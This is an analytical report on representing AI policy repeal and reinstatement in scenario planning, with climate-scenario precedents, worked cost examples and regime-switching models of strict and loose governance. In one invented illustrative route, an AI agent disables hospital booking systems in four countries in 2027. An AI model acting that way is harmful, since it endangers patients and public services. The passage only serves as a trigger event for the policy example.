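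Each new two-valued axis doubles the number of combinations. With a sixth axis, the first British set would have had 64 combinations instead of 32. The 2026 update has six axes, so adding axes for both the strictness and the stability of domestic rules would raise the total from 64 to 256.

The work of checking for contradictions grows more slowly, because the builders compare outcomes in pairs. With n two-valued axes there are 2n(n − 1) pairs, or 60 for six axes and 112 for eight. The added axes cause more difficulty at the end, when the same five scenarios have to illustrate eight contrasts instead of six.

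A stability axis suits plans that depend on whether people trust the rules, such as a ten-year investment in a testing laboratory. It has no dates, so a company can't use it to decide what to do in a particular year.

### Two routes to one end state

A writer can also leave the scenarios as they are and give one or more of them two short histories that lead to the same ending. This shows how an organisation could reach the same world with different costs, staff and contracts. By contrast, "The Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), follows a single history until mid-2027, when a huge training run either disappoints or succeeds, and each result leads to a different ending.

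The best-developed precedent is the set of climate scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. Banks use these scenarios to test how climate change and climate policy could affect them. NGFS (2024) sorts seven long-term scenarios into four categories, and *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) sets out the policy path in each.

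| Scenario | Category | Path of climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Net Zero 2050 | Orderly | Strict policies start at once |
| Low Demand | Orderly | Strict policies, with large changes in behaviour that cut energy use |
| Below 2 °C | Orderly | Policies tighten gradually until countries reach 80% of their net zero targets |
| Delayed Transition | Disorderly | Existing policies until 2030, then strong ones |
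| Nationally Determined Contributions | Hot house world | Countries carry out their pledges for 2030 |
| Current Policies | Hot house world | Existing policies only |
| Fragmented World | Too little, too late | Existing policies until 2030, then only countries with net zero targets tighten, and they reach 80% |

Below 2 °C and Delayed Transition are a gradual and a late route to roughly the same limit on warming. In Delayed Transition, the modellers add one percentage point to the premium that investors demand in 2031 and 2032, to represent a loss of business confidence when policy changes abruptly.

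However, a bank that compares the two routes measures a difference in budget policy as well as in timing. Ju and colleagues explain that governments in the orderly scenarios invest half of their carbon tax revenue and repay debt with the rest, while governments in the other scenarios cut taxes. Writers of AI scenarios should keep everything the same on both routes except the reversal and its consequences.

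None of the seven NGFS scenarios contains a repeal. In Delayed Transition, policy tightens late and suddenly. Hayez, Lécuyer and colleagues (2025), in *NGFS long-term scenarios, narratives and key findings*, call Current Policies the least ambitious scenario in the framework, but even it assumes that governments keep their existing policies. The set covers policies up to March 2024. Sixteen months later, the US Congress cut back many of the clean energy tax credits in its 2022 climate law, a kind of reversal that no scenario in the set included. NGFS plans to publish its next long-term set at the end of 2026.

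The models are also poorly suited to representing unexpected policy changes. Two of the three that produce the NGFS paths assume perfect foresight, meaning that they calculate investments based on the whole future path of policy. Early investments in such a model would therefore already account for a later repeal, unless the modellers fixed those investments in advance.

A fixed end state introduces its own bias, because a government that abandons a required rule must restore it before the final date. A writer who uses only this method will therefore never show a government that fails to restore such a rule in time.

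### Two routes to "Augmented Growth"

In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", the EU and the Five Eyes countries share safety standards for the most capable AI systems by 2030. The Government Office for Science gives the scenario the highest score, 5, for both security and cooperation, and explains that earlier accidents and misuse brought governments together. It doesn't say when they agreed or whether any of them later left. The two routes below fill that gap with invented events and are identical until January 2029.

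In both routes, an AI agent disables hospital booking systems in four allied countries in August 2027, and in May 2028 the allies agree on common tests for the most capable models and promise to accept each other's results. The United States joins through an executive agreement, which a president can leave without a vote in Congress.

In the steady route, the president who takes office in January 2029 stays in the agreement. The allies add shared incident reports that autumn and update the tests in 2030. Some countries outside the group adopt the standards on paper, and the allies suspect several of them of cheating.

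**Withdrawal and return.** The new president, who campaigned on keeping American test results from foreign officials, takes the US out of the agreement in March 2029. The EU and Britain keep the standards. Many American testers move to industry. In February 2030, criminals disrupt payments in several US states using a model that had not been through the shared tests. Banks need four days to restore payments. American developers, who still meet the standards so they can sell in Europe, ask for a single set of tests again. The president rejoins the agreement in June. By December the standards apply everywhere they did before, but the American testers have a backlog, and some allies now suspect Washington as well as the countries outside the group.

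An imaginary small country has no testing laboratory of its own and lets its hospitals and banks use a new model only after seeing American test results. It is considering three plans for 2028 to 2030:

- Relying on American results requires only a liaison office, at €0.5 million a year. If the results stop, the country needs six months to hire a private laboratory, which then charges €8 million a year.
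- A standby contract with a British laboratory adds €1 million a year, plus €2 million a year while the country is using it.
- A laboratory of its own costs €4 million a year.

The American results are missing for 15 months on the second route, so the three-year costs are as follows.

| Plan | Steady route | Withdrawal and return |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on American results | €1.5 million | €7.5 million, with six months without results |
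| American results and a British standby contract | €4.5 million | €7 million, with no gap |
| Own laboratory | €12 million | €12 million, with no gap |

All three plans work in the world of December 2030, so testing them against that end state alone would favour the cheapest, which is to rely on the United States. If q is the probability of the withdrawal route, that plan has an expected cost of €(1.5 + 6q) million, and the standby contract €(4.5 + 2.5q) million. The standby contract is therefore cheaper only if q is above 86%. Considering both routes shows that ministers must also decide how much it is worth to them to avoid six months without results. If it is worth €4 million, the threshold falls to 40%.

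The standby contract could fail because British testers need access to American models, and a president who leaves the agreement might press developers to withhold it. The example doesn't show this weakness. It also leaves out the possibility that the United States never returns to the agreement, because the scenario would then no longer be "Augmented Growth".

### Moves between scenarios

A table of moves lets one scenario turn into another, so it can include a withdrawal that nobody repairs. Of the 20 possible moves between the British scenarios, eight would require AI to lose abilities and eight depend on AI becoming more capable. The remaining four are the moves that a policy reversal could bring about, because they connect scenarios with the same capability score.

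| Move | Possible cause | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| "Augmented Growth" to "Transformation Economy" | Allies abandon shared standards; two companies overtake their rivals | Laws and customs that keep people involved in most tasks |
| "Transformation Economy" to "Augmented Growth" | Governments agree on standards after an accident | Failed competitors and lost jobs don't come back with the rules |
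| "Slow Burn" to "Open Frontier" | Governments stop restricting the release of model weights | Developers may still prefer to keep them secret |
| "Open Frontier" to "Slow Burn" | Governments ban the release of model weights | Copies already online stay there |

The table takes about a page, and most of the effort is in the expert work of finding a believable cause for each move. It suits scenario sets that users already know. A writer can leave the moves without numbers or assign each one a transition probability, the chance of going from one state to another in a given period.

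The NGFS scenarios include some policy changes without listing them. Current Policies, Delayed Transition and Fragmented World follow existing policies until 2030 and then diverge. A bank can therefore treat 2030 as a branch point, but every branch either keeps existing policy or tightens it.

### A reversal added to every scenario

A stress test leaves the published scenarios unchanged. The workshop leader announces, for example, that the largest government behind a rule has just withdrawn it, and asks each group how well its plan would still work. Each scenario needs two rounds, one in which the rule returns after 15 months and one in which it never does. With five scenarios and 20 minutes a round, the test takes three hours and 20 minutes.

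The same policy reversal will matter more in some scenarios than in others. In "Take-Off", governments already neglect safety, so withdrawing a safety standard changes little. In "Open Frontier", Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems, so a reversal in Beijing would be a better test.

The central banks developed a similar idea for climate policy. NGFS's *Conceptual note on short-term climate scenarios* (2023) proposes five stories, each lasting three to five years, that add sudden shocks to a long-run policy path it describes as typically smooth. In "Sudden wake-up call", politicians delay climate policy until an event such as a natural disaster makes them tighten it quickly. The design then requires economic and financial variables to return towards a long-term baseline. That may be reasonable for interest rates, but an AI testing agency that has lost its staff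 may not recover within five years.

### A scenario defined by instability

The last method is to write a separate scenario about unstable policy. In an AI version, called "Stop and Start", US legal duties for frontier developers might begin in 2027, end in 2029 and begin again in 2030. Large developers keep their compliance teams throughout, small ones wait to see which rules last, and insurers write their own conditions because they no longer expect the law to stay in place.

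Climate researchers recently built a scenario around a repeal. Van Vuuren et al. (2026) describe new emission scenarios for the next round of international climate modelling. *The Carbon Dioxide Removal implications of the new CMIP7 future emission scenarios*, by Harris, describes the "High" scenario as consistent with governments rolling back current policies, and "Medium" with policies frozen as of 2025. Pielke puts warming in 2100 at about 3.4 °C in High and 3.0 °C in Medium. He also quotes the warning in the scenario paper that High is not business as usual, and expects some users to ignore it. An AI scenario built on repeal needs an equally clear label.

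Including repeal can also change which futures count as plausible. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents software for projecting regional climates, describes the older high-emission scenarios as rather implausible unless governments make a major policy reversal.

The High scenario still represents only one change of direction. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) uses an older overshoot scenario that also changes direction only once, with emissions following a very high path until 2040, when drastic cuts begin. Policy only tightens in that scenario, even though emissions reverse. Other climate scenarios assume that policy tightens steadily. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, describes the Inevitable Policy Response scenarios as having a "ratchet effect", in which governments become more ambitious as climate damage grows.

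Adding an instability scenario usually means dropping another one. When the central banks added two scenarios in an earlier update, they dropped one called Divergent Net Zero, as IPE reported. An instability scenario can also mislead users into thinking that policy is steady in all the other scenarios. It is most useful for organisations that would suffer from repeated change itself, such as testing firms and small developers.

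### Choosing a method

| Method | What it shows | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability axis | Whether people can rely on the rules | Twice as many combinations | The set is still at the design stage and trust in rules matters to most users |
| Two routes to one end state | How a reversal changes the cost of a plan | About a page for each scenario treated this way | The end state is fixed and the plan runs for several years |
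| Table of moves | Reversals that lead to a different world | Expert time to find causes | Users already know the scenarios |
| Stress test | Whether a plan survives a withdrawal | Workshop time | Nobody can change the published set |
| Instability scenario | Life under repeated change | One place in the set | Repeated change is itself a main threat to the users |

For a set like the British one, the builders could sensibly start by writing two routes for the most relevant scenario and stress-testing the rest. Neither step requires them to select the scenarios again.

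### Three objections

A rule that is repealed and reinstated can cost more than one that stays in force without interruption for the same total time. Suppose complying costs a company €2 million a year, and starting a compliance programme or restarting a closed one costs €3 million. A rule that applies in years one and two of four costs €7 million, while a rule that applies in years one and three costs €10 million. Some planners see oscillation as noise around a level and prefer to plan for the average, which works if costs depend only on how long a rule is in force.

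The objection is stronger in parts of climate science. The tool that estimates climate impacts for the central banks assumes that most impacts depend on how much the world has warmed, not when it reached that level. But timing can matter a great deal for AI, because a developer that publishes a model's weights during a gap in the rules cannot take them back.

Adding reversals can make scenarios harder to use, and the NGFS note says that five narratives might be too many for users. A writer can limit the burden by including a reversal only if it could change which plan the user chooses. It could in the small-country example, because the standby contract is cheaper on one route and more expensive on the other. If the same plan is best on both routes, the writer can cover the reversal in one sentence in an annex.

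The third objection is that readers who see rules repeatedly undone may conclude that making them is pointless. That criticism would be fair if every law in the story failed, but in the withdrawal route the European and British standards survive and give American developers a reason to ask for the old system back. The American withdrawal was also easy because the United States had used an executive agreement, which is something negotiators could try to change. A writer worried about fatalism can add a repeal attempt that fails, as the 2017 attempt to repeal most of the Affordable Care Act did.

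### Signs of bad work

The NGFS note calls the trigger in "Sudden wake-up call" a "sunspot", an outside event with no economic effect of its own. This works for economists who only want to study the consequences, but it gives a policy planner nothing to watch for. In the note's own precedent, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants in 2010, despite an earlier plan to close them, and returned to a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. A good scenario of this reversal would include the earlier phase-out plan and the public opposition to nuclear power, because they made a fast return possible.

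Policy swings of equal size every four years are easy to write into a scenario but uncommon in the record of AI policy. This pattern is believable for a simple order that each president can sign or revoke, such as the notices about union membership that four presidents in turn required or dropped. It is much less believable for a statute, or for a testing system that takes years to build.

If a repealed rule returns in June and everything works as before in July, the writer has forgotten the staff who left and the companies that stopped preparing. To check for this, the writer can compare the day before the repeal with the day after the rule returns. If the two descriptions are identical, the reversal has had no lasting effect on the story, and the writer should either add its consequences or explain what prevented them.

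## Modelling governance that switches between regimes

A writer who describes two routes to the same end state chooses each reversal by hand, which becomes laborious when a plan runs for ten years or more and could meet several reversals. A model can generate thousands of paths from a few stated probabilities, and its builder can count how often the plan fails. The simplest suitable model has two regimes. A regime is a distinct state of governance, such as strict or loose, that lasts for a time and can give way to another. All probabilities and rates below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or the record of actual rules.

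### The two-regime model

Governance is either strict or loose in each year. A strict regime turns loose within a year with probability a, and a loose one turns strict with probability b. This is a Markov model, which means that next year's chances depend only on this year's regime and not on how it came about. If Pₜ is the probability that governance is strict in year t, then

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)Pₜ + b(1 − Pₜ).

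Strict regimes that last contribute (1 − a)Pₜ, and loose regimes that tighten contribute b(1 − Pₜ). Over many years Pₜ settles at the value that the equation leaves unchanged, π = b/(a + b), which is the long-run share of strict years. The distance from π is multiplied by 1 − a − b each year, so

P(strict in year t) = π + (x₀ − π)(1 − a − b)ᵗ,

where x₀ is 1 if governance starts strict and 0 if it starts loose. A strict regime lasts 1/a years on average.

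With a = b = 0.25 and a loose start, half of all years are strict in the long run. The chance of strict governance is 0.375 in year 2, 0.438 in year 3 and 0.469 in year 4. But the chance that governance is strict in all three of those years is 0.375 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.211. Governance is strict in none of the three years on 35% of paths, and in some but not all of them on the remaining 44%.

The yearly chances never fall, so a chart of them looks like a slow, steady tightening. Yet 26% of the individual paths contain a repeal within four years, and 76% contain one within ten. A scenario builder who publishes only the average therefore reintroduces the assumption that rules only tighten.

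The long-run share also doesn't show how often governance switches. If a and b are equal, half of all years are strict in the long run, whether both are 0.05 or 0.5. But the long-run chance that any three consecutive years are all strict is 45% when both are 0.05, 28% when both are 0.25 and 12.5% when both are 0.5.

### Danger within a short period

These differences matter most if the danger from AI is concentrated in a short period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger is assumed to fall in the last three. Under that assumption, a rule that applied for the first 15 months and then lapsed would cover 83% of the period but only a quarter of the danger, so an average over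 the period can be misleading.

Yearly steps are too coarse for an 18-month takeoff period. In a model with monthly steps, a switching chance of about 2.8% a month gives the same results at yearly checks as a = b = 0.25. If governance is strict when the takeoff period begins, it has a 60% chance of staying strict for all 18 months and a 65% chance of being strict throughout the last three. Using the long-run share instead would give 50%.

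Nobody knows how long it would take to get from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one forecaster gave a 30% chance that it would happen within a year and a 60% chance that it would happen within three. If *a*, the annual probability that a strict regime ends, is 0.25, the regime has a 75% chance of lasting one more year and a 42% chance of lasting three. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to work on safety, but also leaves more time for politicians to repeal the rules.

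### Adding oversight capacity

In the two-regime model, a rule that returns after a repeal works as if it had never been repealed. To represent hysteresis, the builder can add a variable K, ranging from 0 to 1, for oversight capacity, meaning the staff, tests and access to models that a government needs to enforce its rules. In a strict year K grows by 0.2(1 − K), so growth slows as capacity approaches its maximum. In a loose year K halves.

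The capacity K that remains after four strict years and four loose years can depend heavily on their order. Starting from K = 0, four strict years in a row raise K to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, and four loose years then cut it to a sixteenth of that.

| Order of the four strict years | K after year 4 | K after year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Alternating, starting strict | 0.14 | 0.16 |
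| All at the end | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The best order depends on when the danger comes. The country that regulated late is far better prepared if it comes in year 8 but has no capacity if it comes in year 4.

The gaps depend on the assumption that capacity is slow to build and quick to lose. If K instead closed half the distance to 1 in each strict year and lost a fifth of its value in each loose one, the three orders would leave K at 0.38, 0.65 and 0.94 after eight years. The ranking would be the same, but early regulation would leave some capacity at the end instead of almost none.

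Frequent switching also lowers average capacity. If strict and loose years alternate indefinitely, K averages 0.25. If governance switches with a probability of 0.25 a year, so that regimes last four years on average, K averages 0.33. Half of the years are strict in both cases, but longer strict periods give capacity more time to build up.

Some of what a strict regime produces does not decay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as adding to a stock of knowledge that never shrinks. In the model, a year of research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%, so early work protects for longer. The paper estimates that a programme of safety research concentrated early in the takeoff period, using computing power taken from customers, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% (a scenario input, not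 a forecast) to 51%. A model of policy reversals should therefore keep published knowledge, which survives a repeal, in a separate stock from the staff and access that a repeal erodes.

### Switches tied to elections and incidents

A constant yearly chance of switching ignores the election calendar. The model builder can instead raise the chance in years when a new US president takes office and lower it in the other three. If the chance of a switch in either direction is 44% in inauguration years and 10% in ordinary ones, the model gives almost the same probabilities at four-year intervals as a constant 25%. But a strict regime has a 73% chance of surviving the three ordinary years of a term in the election version, compared with 42% in the constant one. For a danger that falls within a single presidential term, the choice between these versions can matter more than the long-run share of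 time spent in each regime.

The chance of a switch in ordinary years should be above zero, because the Trump administration changed course in 2026 without an election. To include party, the builder can use four states, one for each combination of governing party and regime. This raises the number of switching probabilities from two to twelve, because a model with n states has n(n − 1) of them. Some can be set close to zero between elections, when the White House rarely changes party.

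Economists have also linked regime switches to events. *US Monetary and Fiscal Policy Regime Changes* (2020) models a "systematic" switching process, in which unobserved factors, rather than pure chance, determine the policy regime.

The yearly chance of tightening, b, can depend on incidents instead of being fixed. If serious incidents happen at a rate of one a year and each has a 30% chance of producing strict rules, then b is 1 − e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.26. If incidents become twice as frequent, b rises to 0.45. If the yearly chance of loosening, a, stays at 0.25, the long-run share of strict years rises from 51% to 64%. The model can then show strict governance becoming more common as AI becomes more dangerous, which it cannot do with a constant b.

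A government that waits for incidents before tightening its rules may act too late. Suppose that, in a loose regime, incidents produce strict rules at a rate of 0.3 a year and catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.1 a year. The probability that a catastrophe comes before the strict rules is then 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25%. Strict rules may also prevent the incidents that keep voters interested in the rules. The scenario builder can represent this by raising the repeal rate, a, after several years without incidents.

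### Estimating the switching rates

The AI record is too short to estimate a and b. Biden's executive order was revoked after 448 days, or 1.23 years, which gives an estimated hazard rate of about 0.8 a year. If the 448 days are treated as a fixed observation period containing one event, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.5 a year. At the lower end the average order would last almost 50 years, and at the upper end about 80 days. Treating the 448 days as a waiting time that ended with the revocation reduces the upper limit to 3.0 a year, but the interval is still too wide to be of much use.

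A hazard rate λ corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − e^(−λ), so the first interval covers values of a from 2% to 99%. It would take about eight revocations to estimate the rate to within a factor of two in either direction.

Pooling more rules is of limited help. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for about eleven months and Trump's June order for about six, and nobody had repealed either. Adding them gives one event in 2.7 years of combined time in force, and an interval from 0.01 to 2.1 events a year. The narrower interval depends on assuming that a Californian statute and a presidential order are equally easy to end, which they are not.

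Estimates of b also depend on what the builder counts as strict. If only binding federal duties count, nobody restored them in the 684 days from the revocation to 5 December 2026. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at three divided by the time observed, here 1.6 a year, so the data exclude only values of b above 80%. If Trump's voluntary access scheme counts as strict, the loose regime ended after 498 days and the estimated rate is about 0.7 a year.

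Builders therefore need reference classes, which are larger groups of similar cases. The studies of revocation and programme survival described earlier supply several. A builder can treat such a class as earlier observation of the same rule, which statisticians call using a gamma prior. A yearly rate of 4.5%, in the range found for federal domestic programmes, equals one event in about 22 years. Adding Biden's order makes two events in about 23 years, or 8.5% a year. A builder who considers the class highly relevant might give it ten times the weight by counting it as ten events in 222 years, which makes the combined rate 4.9%.

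The calculation requires the builder to judge how similar the cases are, which no formula can determine. An order that the opposing party has promised to revoke belongs in a much riskier class than the average programme.

### Precedents in economics

The standard method for modelling these switches comes from research on business cycles. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) lets the parameters of an equation for economic growth depend on a regime that follows a Markov process. The economist does not observe the regime and has to infer it from the data. Hamilton applied the method to US output after the Second World War and found recurring shifts between positive and negative growth, which he proposed as an objective way to define recessions. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output, which resembles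 hysteresis in governance.

Hamilton's approach is more useful for detecting changes in enforcement than repeals, because the text of an AI law is public but enforcement can weaken while the text stays the same. For example, a regulator might announce at least one enforcement action in 60% of quarters under a strict regime and in 10% under a loose one. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees two quarters without an action should put the chance of strict enforcement at 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.9²), or about 16%, if the regime did not change in between.

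Economists have also questioned whether the chance of a switch stays constant as a regime ages. Kim and Nelson, in *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, combined regime switching with tests of "duration dependence", meaning that the chance of leaving a regime depends on how long it has lasted. A builder who expects policy feedback to protect a law should let *a*, the chance of leaving the regime, fall over time.

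The closest economic precedent is a study of government policy. *Fluctuating Macro Policies and the Fiscal Theory* (Davig and Leeper, 2007) estimates switching rules for US monetary and fiscal policy. The monetary rule sets the interest rate according to inflation and the state of the economy, and the fiscal rule sets taxes according to government debt and other variables. The paper then places the estimated switching process in a standard model of the economy. It concludes that the long-run pattern of policy determines what kind of equilibrium the economy reaches, so data from the whole period support better conclusions than data from the current regime alone. An AI company deciding whether to build a compliance team likewise has to consider the regimes that may follow the current one.

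Economists have also studied how companies invest when a policy may be reversed. Dani Rodrik argued in 1991 that even moderate doubt about whether a reform will last can act like a heavy tax on investment, because companies cannot recover money they have already invested if the government changes course. Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf showed in 1999 that uncertainty can also speed up investment. When a government switches a tax credit on and off, companies hurry to invest while they can claim it. An AI developer that expects strict rules to return might similarly bring forward a large training run.

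The value of a private testing laboratory depends partly on the chance that strict rules return after a repeal. In this example, the laboratory earns €1 million in each strict year and has no income or costs in loose years, and its investors value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If strict rules were permanent, the laboratory would be worth €10 million. With a = b = 0.25, it is worth €5.9 million in a strict year and €4.1 million in a loose one. If a repeal were always final, it would be worth only €3.1 million in a strict year. A laboratory that costs €5 million is therefore worth building in a strict year only if investors expect a repealed rule to have a fair chance of returning.

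### A precedent in climate policy

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, model public opinion and climate policy as influencing each other, whereas most climate models take policy as given. Their model represents policy as a single effective carbon price, which becomes a subsidy to emissions if it falls below zero. The price changes each year according to how many people support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral.

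A "status quo bias" slows these changes. The higher the bias, the larger the majority needed for a change, equally for increases and decreases. Past policy changes can also alter the bias. In the reinforcing version, an early policy creates an industry that lobbies against reversal and for further change, as wind power did in Texas. In the balancing version, a small step leads established companies to resist the next one.

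Moore and colleagues compared the model with public opinion and carbon prices in nine wealthy countries from 2013 to 2020, then ran it 100,000 times to 2100. They grouped the runs into five clusters, whose average warming ranged from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C. The largest contained 48% of the runs. Two clusters in which climate policy was delayed by several decades made up just over 5%, and their typical features included an unresponsive political system. Frances Moore, the lead author, said in a UC Davis release, *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, that small changes in political responsiveness can sometimes trigger "a cascade of feedbacks".

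The two-regime model can include a similar feedback if the chance of reversal, a, falls as capacity, K, grows. Setting a to 0.25(1 − K) instead of a constant 0.25 raises the chance that a new strict regime lasts at least five years from 32% to 53%.

The climate model can represent policy that weakens as well as policy that strengthens, but three of its features suit AI less well. First, its policy changes gradually, which fits budgets and enforcement better than executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in a day. Second, the model applies the same bias to changes in both directions, although revoking an executive order is much easier than passing a statute. Third, the published policy paths are averages over clusters of runs, which can hide reversals in individual runs.

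Moore and colleagues also had limited data, and could learn little about the political parameters from eight years of figures from nine countries, beyond some evidence of a status quo bias. They held every parameter fixed within a run, so political institutions never changed during the century.

### Governance in current AI models

Quantitative models of AI progress mostly describe technology and investment. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 forecasts how AI will automate its own development. Its inputs are computing power, human labour, the automation of coding and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and they include no laws or government decisions. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a loop that does not include politics. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

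By late 2026 the AI Futures Project was using its model to test policies. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

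The modeller sets the policy variable in these runs. In one of Lifland's cases, the policy ends after delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks, which postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The start and end dates were inputs rather than results of elections, lobbying or incidents.

A model that holds policy constant cannot show how repeal would affect the estimates. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period achieves little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If a government withdrew the rule, the company could start using the newer model the same day. The choice of policy would also depend on how long it was likely to last. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap on computing power for research, which slows progress at once,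 with a waiting rule, which has more long-term benefits. A planner who expects strict regimes to be short should give more weight to the cap.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They want governments to use that year to set up a "more durable policy regime". The estimate leaves open whether the cap itself would last long enough to cause that delay.

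Gan's work goes further by letting an agreement become unsustainable for reasons inside the model. Two countries pause frontier development while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation is sustainable only while catching up would take at least 6.89 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

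In the two-regime model, the parameter a rises as the agreement ages. But Gan holds each country's values fixed and solves for the decisions at one review date, so the example doesn't include a new government with different aims or an agreement that collapses and returns. A change of government could matter even if the agreement's age did not. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If the United States and China each had an independent 5% chance of leaving each year, the probability that the pause would last all five years would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

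Related papers treat policy as a commitment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) represents slower development as a pause or a smaller share of computing power for research, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies limits on risk alongside promises about timing. These papers can show what a rule would achieve if governments kept it. Peterson does model a change of government, but only one in the main version.

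A builder can connect the two kinds of model without rewriting either. The switching model produces the dates when a rule starts and ends, which the builder enters into the AI model as a policy schedule. The AI model then gives the date of each milestone, and the builder can use these dates to raise the rate of incidents in the switching model. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution of delays that accounts for repeal. The result will be no more reliable than a and b, so the builder should try several values of each.

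### When a tree is enough

The election tree for 2031 described earlier is a small switching model with different chances at each step. A Markov model with the same chances would give the same answer. A planner can write out and discuss every path when there are three yearly checks, but ten checks produce over a thousand paths, so it becomes worthwhile to calculate the result with a Markov model.

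A tree can also be more accurate than the two-regime model, because its branches can depend on what happened earlier. The two-regime model gives every loose year the same chance of tightening. But a country that has just repealed a testing law may tighten faster than one that never had such a law, because some of what the law set up survives the repeal. The modeller can add "loose after a repeal" as a third regime, but must then estimate six switching probabilities from almost no data.

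Even with good data, switching models do not always improve forecasts. Goodwin (1993), in *Business-Cycle Analysis With a Markov-Switching Model*, applied Hamilton's method to eight developed economies and found only marginal improvements over simpler linear models. AI governance has far fewer observations. If a and b could each be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the long-run share of strict years could be anything from 20% to 80%, and a precise figure from the model would hide that uncertainty.

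The switching model is worth building when a plan could meet more than two or three reversals, when it depends on an unbroken period of strict rules, or when the builder has to track something that accumulates and decays, such as capacity. A company choosing between two plans for 2029 usually meets none of these conditions. It can test both plans on three or four paths from a tree, and needs the switching model only if which plan is better depends on the number or order of reversals. If the builder runs the model, the narrative should follow individual runs, each with its own dated repeals, because averaging the runs produces a smooth path that no government will follow.
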